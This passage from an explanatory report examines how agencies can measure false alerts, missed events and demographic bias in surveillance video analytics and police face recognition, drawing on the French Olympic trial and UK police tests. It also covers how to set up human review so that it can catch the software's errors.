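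Cannes had by far the worst start. During the 13-day film festival, its 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Only the rules for forbidden zones and wrong direction worked, and even for those, fewer than 40 percent of alerts pointed to a real event. Cannes was also the only user to try weapon detection. At the festival, a person scratching their nose could set it off, and it missed some of the guns police officers were carrying.

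Later in the year, Cannes used lower cameras and better settings. At the Christmas market, the software detected soldiers' rifles and a blunt katana won at a fairground stall. The katana alert was the only one in all the town's trials that officers went out to check.

### The time it takes to check

Even a low false alert rate adds up over many cameras. If 300 cameras each raise one false alert a day and an operator needs 30 seconds to dismiss each one, false alerts take up 2.5 hours of staff time a day.

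SNCF did much better than that. Its 1,552 alerts over 56 days come to about 28 a day, or 14 minutes of checking, again assuming 30 seconds each, and it needed no extra staff. The Cannes festival had about 2,860 alerts a day. At the same rate, checking them all would have taken one person nearly 24 hours a day, and the town had one police officer per shift doing it. The officers checked 25,639 of the alerts, about two thirds.

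An agency can use the same calculation to find how much checking time each useful alert requires. RATP received 193 alerts for unattended objects during the Olympics and found two of them relevant to its security work. If each check took 30 seconds, staff spent about 48 minutes checking alerts for each relevant one. An agency may decide that this is acceptable when a bag might contain a bomb.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

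The Comité d’évaluation distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A *technical* false positive is a mistake by the software, such as reporting a puddle as a suitcase. An *operational* false positive matches the settings but is of no interest, such as an authorised worker on the track. The 81 pieces of cleaning equipment among SNCF's unattended objects are operational false positives. Changing the settings might prevent those alerts, but more accurate detection would not.

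Someone has to decide which objects are of interest, and SNCF decided by their contents. It counted luggage and opaque rubbish bags, because staff cannot see what is inside, and gas cylinders, which are dangerous in themselves. It did not count buckets, whose contents are visible, or brooms, which hold nothing.

SNCF's operators handled 1,012 of the 1,552 alerts as they came in and judged 357 of them useful, or 35 percent. The useful share was 57 percent for forbidden-zone alerts and 10 percent for unattended-object alerts. Some of the other 540 alerts probably arrived between 2 and 6:30 in the morning, when no operator was on shift.

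RATP classed 11 of its 1,546 forbidden-zone alerts as operationally relevant, less than 1 percent, although it used the same software as SNCF and had slightly higher technical precision. The gap between the agencies seems to come from how each defined relevance. RATP's total of 14 relevant alerts for the Olympics equals the number its operators passed on to the control post, while SNCF counted any alert its operators considered worth knowing about. Technical precision is therefore easier to compare between agencies, and operational precision is mainly useful for tracking one agency over time.

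Repeated alerts distort both measures. RATP allowed a new alert from the same camera, zone and rule after 30 seconds, because a longer gap might have hidden a second event. A track worker who stays in view for ten minutes can therefore trigger 20 alerts, which increase technical precision and reduce operational precision. An agency should group alerts that belong to the same event before it calculates either measure.

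Few alerts led to an intervention. SNCF recorded seven interventions and the police one. RATP's operators referred 62 cases to the control post, and a few of these led to an intervention. The Comité d'évaluation called the number of interventions extremely low for the money and equipment used, but the Olympics were an unusual time to look for incidents because some 30,000 police and gendarmes were on duty in the Paris region on an average day.

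### Why nobody counted the missed events

The most direct way to count missed events is to have people watch all the footage and compare what they find with the alerts. The four users rarely had the staff or the time to do this. The Comité d’évaluation asked several times for checks on a sample of footage, but only some users did any, and only occasionally. The committee accepted their explanation for crowd movements, which are hard to test, but less readily for simpler events.

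SNCF had planned to measure recall, but told Dumont and de La Gontrie that this would have required simulated incidents or a comparison with real ones, and that the trial's conditions and deadlines did not allow it. SNCF also searched its incident reports for events the software should have caught, and found none that matched the cameras, times and event types in the trial. This is weak evidence about recall, because there may have been no such incidents to miss.

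On 30 July 2024, the Gare de Lyon had problems with its passenger flow, but the software sent no density alert. SNCF checked the camera views and found that none of the cameras with a density rule could have seen any overcrowding. The software had not failed, but passengers in any crowd would have been at the same risk as if it had. An agency that wants to know how many incidents it will catch therefore has to count events outside the cameras' view as missed too.

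At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software flagged two police patrols that had entered the forbidden zone. Committee members asked whether any other patrols had entered without an alert, which nobody had checked. The prefecture then did so and found that only those two had entered that day, so the software had detected two out of two. The check was easy and needed no actors, and the prefecture could have repeated it every day of the Games.

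The committee had also wanted staff to leave bags, enter closed zones and simulate fires to see whether alerts followed. Because the trial lacked these tests, another agency can use its results to estimate how many of its own alerts will be false, but not how many intruders the software will miss.

### What the French parliament did with the results

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded in February 2025 that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. They proposed another round of the experiment, with more products, more freedom for users to choose and set up the software, and clearer rules for evaluation. All four users wanted to continue. Their opinion is some evidence for continuing, since they had worked with the alerts, but they had also classed the alerts as correct or false themselves.

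The legal authority for the trial expired on 31 March 2025. In December 2025, deputies were examining a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics that would restart the trial on the same terms until 31 December 2027. The Senate had already passed the bill, adding a guarantee that the evaluation committee would be independent. Riotton (2025), in *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, supported the time limit because the French constitution allows experimental laws only for a limited period. She also noted that the renewed trial would end more than two years before the Games it was supposed to help protect. The amendment proposed in 2026 would move the end date to 31 December 2030, after the Games.

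### A test an agency can run

Outside tests can help an agency choose a product, but they don't replace a test on its own cameras. Western Australia's police cite tests of face recognition by Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but note that the good results come from controlled environments. Agencies have less outside evidence on incident alerts, for which Kourtellis and colleagues found few standards. In France, results in the stations differed from those in the ministry's own tests because camera height, weather, light and crowds were different.

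An agency can measure recall directly by staging events. Staff leave a bag, walk the wrong way or step into a closed zone while a colleague notes the time and place, and the agency then checks which of these events raised an alert. Staged events also reveal basic mistakes. At the Nice–Cannes marathon, the software had the permitted direction reversed, and the vendor could not correct it before the race ended. One person walking past the camera in each direction the day before would have exposed the error.

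Staging more events gives a more precise estimate of recall. If the software catches 9 out of 10 staged events, its true recall could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. If it catches 27 out of 30, the range is about 73 to 98 percent. A reasonable minimum is thirty attempts for each event type, spread over different cameras, hours and weather, and with a varied group of people, since error rates can differ between groups.

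When an agency stages events to test the software, it should place at least some of the bags during rush hour, because an empty station is an easier test. The Comité d'évaluation found that the software usually detected luggage correctly when the area around it was completely clear, which is rare in a station. Track intrusions may be safe to stage only after closing time.

Staff movements provide more test events at no extra cost. Track workers sign in and out, patrols report their position, and armed officers carry visible weapons. Each should raise an alert if a detection rule covers it, so the agency can compare its records with the alerts, as the prefecture eventually did at Vaires-sur-Marne. For live face recognition, volunteers can put their own photographs on the watchlist and walk past the cameras at agreed times.

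**Sampled footage.** People watch randomly chosen stretches of video, without seeing the alerts, and write down every event they find. This works well for common events such as crowding but is nearly useless for rare ones. If one bag a day is left in view of 300 cameras, that is one event in 7,200 hours of video, and someone who watches 100 of those hours has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it.

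For rare events, the agency can instead lower the threshold on a few cameras for a day and have someone check the additional alerts. The normal setting would have missed every real event among them. The count of these events is a minimum, because some events may score below the lower threshold too.

**Results by camera and hour.** A single camera can skew the average. SNCF had to correct its figures for April 2024 because a vandalised camera had distorted the number of alerts. Suppose an agency gets 300 alerts in a week and half are false, but 120 of the false ones come from one camera that faces the morning sun. Without those 120 alerts, precision would be 83 percent. The agency should move that camera or switch off its alert rule in the morning, and leave the other cameras unchanged.

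Before the test starts, the agency should write down the share of correct alerts below which it will turn off an alert type. This limit can differ by event. One correct alert in ten may be enough for alerts about people on the track, but far too few where each alert sends an officer to question somebody. If the agency sets the limit after seeing the results, it can easily find reasons to keep software it has already paid for.

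The limit has to cover recall as well as precision, or the agency can pass its own test by raising the threshold until the software reports almost nothing. During the Olympics, RATP's crowd-movement rule produced no alerts, correct or false.

A software update can improve or worsen any of these figures, so the agency should test again after each one. It can save the video of its staged events and run the new version on the same recordings, which makes the comparison fair and takes little staff time. It should not give those recordings to the vendor for training, because the software would then do better on them than on new footage. Replaying the recordings also won't show whether a camera has moved since the last test. After maintenance or a knock, the region of interest may cover the wrong part of the platform, so someone has to stage a few events there again.

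## Which scenes and which people the software misreads

Many of the software's mistakes come from conditions a reviewer can see in the picture, such as glare, distance or a crowd. Face recognition can also make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. A reviewer can't see this difference in a single alert, so someone has to measure it.

### What to look for in the picture

**Light.** In the dark, the picture turns grainy and moving people blur. Headlights, low sun or a reflection on a wet floor can leave a white patch with no detail, whose edge can look like an object. A reviewer should doubt an alert whose box sits on a shadow, a reflection or a bright patch, especially if the box disappears when the light changes.

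**Distance.** Suppose a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 20 metres of platform. Each metre gets 96 pixels, so a 20-centimetre pistol is about 19 pixels long. If the software first shrinks the picture to 640 pixels across, the pistol is only about 6 pixels long. Enlarging the picture adds no detail for the reviewer. If the object is only a dark smudge at the original size, the software may have based its label on something else, such as the position of a hand.

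**Compression.** Cameras compress video by discarding fine detail, which saves storage and bandwidth. Signs of heavy compression are square blocks, smeared textures and edges that trail behind a moving person. The stored copy may be more compressed than the video the software analysed, leaving the reviewer with a worse picture. In a 2017 test of traffic software at three levels of video quality, detection rose from 25 percent at the lowest level to 80 percent at the highest, and false alerts fell from 28 percent to 12.5 percent.

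**Hidden bodies and crowds.** When a pillar or another passenger hides part of someone, the software's box may cover only a head and shoulder, or change size from frame to frame. In a crowd, there may be fewer boxes than people, or one box around two people. If the alert depends on how long someone stayed or who left a bag, the reviewer should replay the recording around any moment when the boxes don't match the people.

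The camera's angle can cause the software to misjudge where people are. When a camera looks along a platform, people who are metres apart overlap in the picture, and someone leaning over the platform edge can appear to be on the track. If the picture doesn't show the person's feet, the reviewer should look for a second camera before accepting the location the software gives.

Even in a sharp image, the software can mistake one thing for another that looks similar, such as steam for smoke. It helps to ask what else of that size and shape is normally found at that location.

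**Moved cameras.** A saved picture of the correct view makes it easy to see whether a camera has turned or zoomed since staff drew the region of interest.

### Three products on six traffic cameras

Moving the cameras had a large effect on results in a test in Broward County, Florida, published in August 2026. In early 2025, researchers ran three commercial incident detection systems for about six weeks on six existing highway cameras, which staff could turn and zoom. Each vendor chose its own detection zones and settings. The researchers counted an alert as false if the video did not confirm an incident.

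The systems raised 1,638 alerts for stopped vehicles, nearly two thirds of them while a camera was away from its usual view. Many of those were false or came after an operator had zoomed in on an incident that staff already knew about. The researchers excluded them all, so the table covers only cameras in their normal position.

| | Stopped-vehicle alerts | Precision outside rush hour | Precision in rush hour | Pedestrian alerts | Precision |
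|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 163 | 71% | 56% | 18 | 61% |
| System 2 | 341 | 44% | 41% | 32 | 75% |
| System 3 | 84 | 59% | 19% | 29 | 100% |

System 3 was the worst at detecting stopped vehicles in rush hour and the best at detecting pedestrians, so an agency can't choose a product based on one overall score. System 2 raised the most correct alerts for stopped vehicles (about 157, compared with 107 and 27 for the other two systems) and also the most false ones.

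The systems also failed for different reasons. Of System 1's 56 false alerts for stopped vehicles, 48 were cars in stop-and-go traffic. The French evaluators would probably call these operational false positives, because the car really had stopped. A longer time limit would remove some of them but would also delay or lose real alerts, and only one of the three systems let users change the limit. System 2 mostly mistook things such as shadows, reflections, signs and construction barrels for vehicles. In the rain it raised 45 alerts for stopped vehicles, 42 of them false, while the other two systems raised only one in total. Officers therefore have good reason to doubt an alert from System 2 when the picture shows a wet road.

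Outside rush hour, one camera accounted for 55 of System 2's 113 false alerts for such objects, many of them caused by glare at night. The other two systems had no unusual trouble with that camera. If an agency changes its software, different cameras may therefore become a problem.

The researchers did not count the incidents that all three systems missed. In an earlier 12-week trial of one product on 24 cameras of the same type, the software caught only 14 percent of the events that people found by watching.

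### When false alerts fall on some people more than others

Suppose two groups of 50,000 people pass a face recognition camera. The false positive rate is 0.01 percent for group A and 0.1 percent for group B, so the software raises 5 false alerts in group A and 50 in group B. The overall rate of 0.055 percent meets the British police guideline of fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 people, but it doesn't show that the rate for group B is ten times the rate for group A.

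An alert about someone in group B is also weaker evidence than one about someone in group A. If each group includes 10 people on the watchlist and the software finds 9 of the 10 in each, 64 percent of the alerts about group A are correct (9 of 14), compared with 15 percent for group B (9 of 59). Officers who have learned that about a quarter of all alerts are correct will trust the alerts about group B too much.

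Published test results are often averages across everyone tested, which can hide differences between groups. According to Policing Insight, the 16 leading algorithms in the evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) miss fewer than 1 percent of the people they should recognise, with false positives held at 0.3 percent. A false positive rate of 0.05 percent for half the people and 0.55 percent for the other half would produce the same 0.3 percent average. An agency therefore needs the rates for each group before it can rely on these results.

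### The software behind Britain's face searches

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives separate rates for each group. The Home Office (the UK interior ministry) commissioned this test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database, version 5.5 of a Cognitec program.

The laboratory searched for photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. The database included the volunteer's own photograph in some searches but not in others. When it did not, any face returned above the threshold was a false match. The false positive rate in this table is the share of searches without the volunteer's photograph in the database that returned at least one false match.

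| Threshold | Recall, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.80, the rate was 0.04 percent for white volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers. The rate for Black men was 0.4 percent, so the high rate for Black volunteers came almost entirely from women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those over 41.

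These errors harm people in the database who look like the unknown person in the searched image, rather than that person. These lookalikes usually belong to the same group as the unknown person and may become suspects.

A higher threshold shrinks the gaps in percentage points, as people who defend the technology often reply. The difference in false match rates between Black and white women fell from 57 points at 0.70 to 10 points at 0.80, and to zero at 0.90. But the ratio between their rates rose from about 5 to 1 at 0.70 to almost 100 to 1 at 0.80. The difference in points matters more to the people in the database, because it determines how many extra false matches there are. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but a gap opened in recall, which was 98 percent for Asian volunteers, 91 percent for white volunteers and 87 percent for Black volunteers.

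*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was biased and ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council would not tell the reporters which threshold is now in use.

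That fall is much steeper than the laboratory's results would suggest, where recall was still 92 percent at the highest threshold in the table. The images police search with may be far worse than the volunteers' photographs, in which case the forces lost many correct matches. Or many of the lost matches may have been wrong. The forces could find out by checking a sample of them against the outcome of each case.

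The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did not hear about the bias until late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported that the Home Office has asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use face recognition.

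The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia, and there is strong evidence that this software is better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers, reports no errors at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. (Each product has its own scale of scores, so thresholds can't be compared between products.) When the laboratory lowered the threshold until 5 percent of searches returned a false match, the only significant differences it reported were by age. Cognitec's software had large differences by ethnicity even when fewer than 5 percent of searches returned a false match.

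This doesn't guarantee equal results in police work. The test photographs had about 200 pixels between the eyes, while the platform camera in the earlier example would give about 6. Poor images can change the scores, so the range of thresholds that produce no errors may be narrower in practice, or may not exist. The volunteers also included only 60 Black women. Even with no false matches among them, the share of Black women who would be falsely matched could be as high as 5 percent.

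Better software helps only once the police install it. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The current version was 5.9, but the police database still used 5.5.

### Live recognition in Essex

Essex Police scan faces from vans, using software from Corsight. In 2025, University of Cambridge researchers tested it with 188 actors who walked past the cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the software correctly identified Black participants significantly more often than others. It wrongly identified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If ethnicity made no difference, at least four of six wrongly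 identified people would be Black about 4 percent of the time.

Essex Police stopped its deployments after receiving this study and waited for a second one. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used 2022 video of 401 volunteers, who each walked past police cameras about ten times on busy streets in London and Cardiff. Recall was 89 percent at a threshold of 55. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reported recall of 50.7 percent in Chelmsford at the same threshold.

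The laboratory's conditions were easy, which may explain part of the difference. The days were sunny, the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones, and their watchlist photographs were from the same day. Even so, recall varied from 84 to 93 percent between filming days. It varied slightly less between groups, from 86 percent for white men to 94 percent for Black men.

At the threshold of 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between groups. But it recorded only seven false alerts, from three people, which is too few to establish that the groups have equal rates. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the seven, on half of her ten walks. At a threshold of 50, the software produced 21 false alerts from ten people. The rate was 2.7 percent for Black women and zero for white volunteers, and the difference between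 groups was statistically significant.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people. That claim is hard to reconcile with the four people out of six in Chelmsford, or with the laboratory's results at 50 and below.

Essex Police decided to keep the threshold at 55. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, had advised against going below 50 without exceptional need. He also saw no support for going above 55, because the software would miss more offenders. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 63 removed all false alerts but lowered recall from 89 to 83 percent. The force therefore accepted some risk of false alerts to keep the higher recall.

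Essex started using the system again in April 2026 and has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate, a watchlist of 1,800 faces would have produced about six false matches. The watchlists may have been shorter, or the software may have improved, as Essex says the vendor has worked on the disparity. If false alerts stay this rare, a difference between groups in the false positive rate will affect very few people, but the difference in recall would remain.

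Essex Police had earlier based its threshold on a test of different software. Biometric Update reported that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had criticised the force for citing a setting of 0.6 for equal treatment, a figure that came from a test of another company's product. The Metropolitan Police uses that product, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that the product's false positive rate did not vary significantly by race, age or sex at 0.6 or above.

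### Person and weapon detectors

Software that detects people without identifying them could also work less well for some groups. Dark clothing gives less contrast against a dark wall, a child covers fewer pixels than an adult, and a wheelchair changes the outline of the body. On a railway track, the likely harm is that the software will miss someone rather than raise a false alert.

An agency can stage events to test whether the software misses some groups of people more often than others. People of different heights and skin tones, wearing different clothes, follow the same route at the same time of day, some using wheelchairs or walking frames. Small tests won't find moderate differences. To reliably distinguish a detection rate of 95 percent from one of 85 percent, the agency needs about 140 attempts in each group, and more if the same few people repeat the walk.

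Investigating a single alert cannot show whether the software wrongly flags one racial group more often than another. After a weapon detector at a Maryland school mistook a Black student's bag of chips for a gun, the state's education inspector found no evidence of racial bias and reported that the software had reacted to the position of the student's hand, according to the television station WMAR. The student's grandfather still believes the system singles out Black people. To settle the question, someone would have to compare how often the software wrongly flags students of each group who are holding ordinary objects.

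### Watchlists and camera placement

Even when the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone, a group with more faces on the watchlist can get more false alerts. Suppose the software confuses two people from the same group once in 10 million comparisons, in either group, and never confuses people from different groups. The watchlist has 2,000 faces from group A and 8,000 from group B. A passer-by from group A then has a 0.02 percent chance of a false alert, and one from group B has a 0.08 percent chance. If 50,000 people from each group walk past, there will be about 10 false alerts in group A and 40 in group B.

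Now suppose the police use the same algorithm and watchlist but park the van where 80 percent of passers-by belong to group B. Out of 100,000 people, the 20,000 from group A get 4 false alerts and the 80,000 from group B get 64.

False alerts also rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist. For Corsight's software at a threshold of 50, the National Physical Laboratory estimates about 1 false alert in 375 for Black women when the list has 18,000 faces, which fails the police guideline. With 1,800 faces, the estimate is about 1 in 3,750, and the laboratory classes the system as equitable. The ratio between groups is the same with both lists, but the shorter list affects far fewer people.

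In searches of recorded images, whom police search for has a similar effect. The laboratory examined the top-ranked false matches from Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.70. When it searched for equal numbers of people from each group, 37 percent of the false matches were Black women and 4 percent were white men. When it weighted the searches to resemble arrests in England and Wales, 9 percent were Black women and 29 percent were white men. It concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

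Essex Police does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists because, it says, it selects people only from crime data and intelligence. The force could still choose names without considering ethnicity and afterwards count how many people from each group are on the list. Crime data depends on where police patrol and whom they arrest, so a list drawn from it can overrepresent a group even if nobody considers ethnicity. The ICO recommends that all forces test routinely for bias, including bias that comes from the watchlist.

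Placement also affects whom incident alerts flag. If an agency applies a ten-minute bench rule only at stations where homeless people shelter, most of the alerts will be about homeless people, even if the software measures the ten minutes accurately. A reviewer who handles one alert at a time can't detect this. The agency has to compare where it uses the rule with where the incidents it wants to prevent have happened.

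## How to arrange a review that can catch an error

Agencies often answer worries about software errors by saying that a person checks every result. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) quotes guidelines from an association of big-city American police chiefs that call the human check of a face search "arguably the most important" step. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) analyses British discussions about police use of AI. Participants complained that people propose a "human in the loop" without explaining how it would work in practice. Some also worried that supervisors lack the resources to review body-camera footage properly and would rely on the software.

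A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they reject wrong results much more often than right ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well untrained people do this. They paired good-quality photographs of different people whom commercial face recognition software had scored as similar, and added some pairs that showed the same person. Each of 801 volunteers judged 12 pairs. They mistook 21 percent of the most similar pairs of different people for the same person, and recognised only 67 percent of the pairs that did show the same person.

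Suppose the software returns 100 matches, half of them wrong, and a reviewer with these rates checks them all. The reviewer approves about 34 of the 50 correct matches and 10 or 11 of the 50 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the approved matches are still wrong. The check is worth making because it cuts the share of wrong matches by about half, but an officer who hears that "a person has checked it" probably expects fewer errors.

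### Rare errors and long shifts

A stricter threshold leaves the reviewer with harder cases, because the faces in false matches that pass it tend to look alike to people too. Edakoth and colleagues found that volunteers accepted under 10 percent of the false matches that passed only a lax threshold, but over 20 percent of those that also passed a strict one.

This is no reason to choose a lax threshold. A setting that wrongly matches 1 pair in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches per million comparisons, and the volunteers would have let roughly 90 of them through. A setting of 1 in 100,000 produces 10, and they would have let through about 2. But the stricter the threshold, the less an agency can count on its reviewers to catch the errors that remain. The choice of product also matters, since the share of hard false matches that got past the volunteers varied almost twofold among four algorithms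 of similar accuracy.

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom occur. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people looked for pairs of photographs that showed two different people. Participants missed 25 percent of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 percent when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

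In the Western Australian trial, only about 3 percent of the face alerts were wrong, so a reviewer there would get used to approving them. In the Paris metro, only two of RATP's 193 unattended-bag alerts mattered to its security work, and an operator who has dismissed dozens in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites studies in which people became considerably worse at spotting mismatched faces over a single long session. An agency can check its own control room for this decline by comparing decisions from the first and last hours of a shift, and can move staff to other work before it begins.

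Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own check should have contradicted it. A related problem in monitoring is that people stop looking for what the machine doesn't report. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than students without it. They also followed some of its wrong instructions, although instruments that were always correct contradicted those instructions. In a control room, analytics may therefore reduce how much staff notice on cameras that haven't raised an alert.

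### Experience is not enough

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport officers, whose work includes checking candidate lists from face recognition software to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software picked lookalikes for each applicant from more than a million passport photographs. Participants saw eight candidates and had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched. Half the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant.

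| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

The officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, yet they did no better than untrained people. Years in the job made no difference in either professional group. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent, so an agency can gain a lot by testing its staff and giving the task to those who score well.

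Comparing a photograph with a person who is present is also hard. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues found that passport officers accepted 14 percent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Unlike the volunteers in the Edakoth study, reviewers usually know what the software concluded, and this changes their answers. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed volunteers 12 pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343 of them. Some saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or from another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the label did not indicate the correct answer.

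| Label | Different people judged "same" | Same person judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers wanted before answering "same", but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. A label from a human had as much effect as one from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

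The result replicates Fysh and Bindemann, whose participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them. Barragan, Howard and colleagues found a stronger effect when the faces wore masks (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, 2022). Poor station footage may also strengthen the effect, since it too makes faces harder to compare.

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, with 86 people and software that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition, participants saw the software's answer together with the faces. In another, they answered first and saw the software's answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

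Answering before seeing the software's advice made people more resistant to bad advice. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9 percent of all decisions, compared with 2.1 percent when the advice appeared alongside the faces. But in another 1.9 percent of decisions, they had already made the same mistake as the software, so no disagreement prompted a second look. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

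Answering before seeing the system's verdict doesn't fully protect people from its errors. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people answered alone and then saw the verdict of a system that was right 92 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65 to 79 percent, still lower than the system's. But when the system was wrong, their accuracy fell because some of them gave up a correct answer.

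The evidence against showing scores is weaker than the evidence against showing verdicts. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84 to three candidates. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most like the robber, but were about equally likely to pick any of the three. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, based a test on the Italian police system and found that similarity percentages had no significant effect on accuracy. With only 20 people in each of nine groups, they could have missed a moderate effect.

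Most of these participants were volunteers for whom mistakes had little consequence. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites a study in which people made fewer face-matching errors when errors had consequences for them, so police officers may be more careful than the volunteers. But officers also work under pressures that the experiments did not include, and the results for passport staff are a reason not to assume that the job itself makes people accurate.

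### A routine for checking an alert

An operator needs only seconds to dismiss an alert caused by a puddle, but a reviewer should take six steps before the agency acts towards a member of the public. If someone may be in immediate danger, protective action, such as stopping a train, comes first.

1. Watch the footage before looking at the score or label. An operator can't forget that an alert has arrived, but the screen can play the clip first and name the event after the operator has answered. The drawback is that a small object is easy to overlook without a marker, so the reviewer should be able to switch one on for a second viewing.

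2. Write down what is visible and how sure you are. "Dark object, about the length of a hand" is an observation, while "gun" is already a conclusion. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent of those who had said "definitely". Stewart and Kukucka also describe fingerprint examiners who changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A written note doesn't stop reviewers from changing their minds, but it shows that they did.

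3. Name an innocent explanation and look for it. If a bag seems abandoned, another camera may show its owner standing nearby. In Stewart and Kukucka's test with scores, 110 of the 149 participants picked one of the three candidates as the robber, although all three were presumably innocent. People evidently find it hard to answer "none of them". The experiments did not test this step itself, but White and colleagues found that their examiners mostly did better by choosing fewer wrong faces, which suggests a better eye for differences.

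4. Seek corroboration. People and software tend to fail on the same pairs of faces, according to earlier work that Mueller and colleagues cite, so a reviewer who also finds two faces alike has added less than it seems. A ticket record or proof of where the person was can add much more. A criminal record doesn't show that someone was at the scene, yet Stewart and Kukucka's participants most often misidentified the candidate who supposedly had similar past convictions. Reviewers should therefore compare the faces before they read anything about the suspect.

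5. Choose the least intrusive response that settles the doubt. In the example of 100 matches, a quarter of those the reviewer approved were wrong. If the response is a polite question, an innocent person loses a minute. A search or an arrest costs that person far more, and the reviewer's approval alone is too weak a basis for either.

6. Record the decision, including decisions to dismiss an alert. If testing shows that a third of alerts are false and a reviewer has rejected almost none, the agency knows that this review isn't working.

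### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each accept 20 percent of wrong matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4 percent would get past both. In practice, a pair of faces that fools one person is more likely to fool the next. If the second reviewer accepts half of the wrong matches that the first accepted, 10 percent get past both.

Requiring two approvals also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer recognises 67 percent of them and their mistakes are unrelated, both will recognise only 45 percent. The agency should decide in advance what happens when the reviewers disagree. For a face search, it can treat the result as unresolved until other evidence turns up. For an alert about a person on the track, one reviewer's concern should be enough to stop the train.

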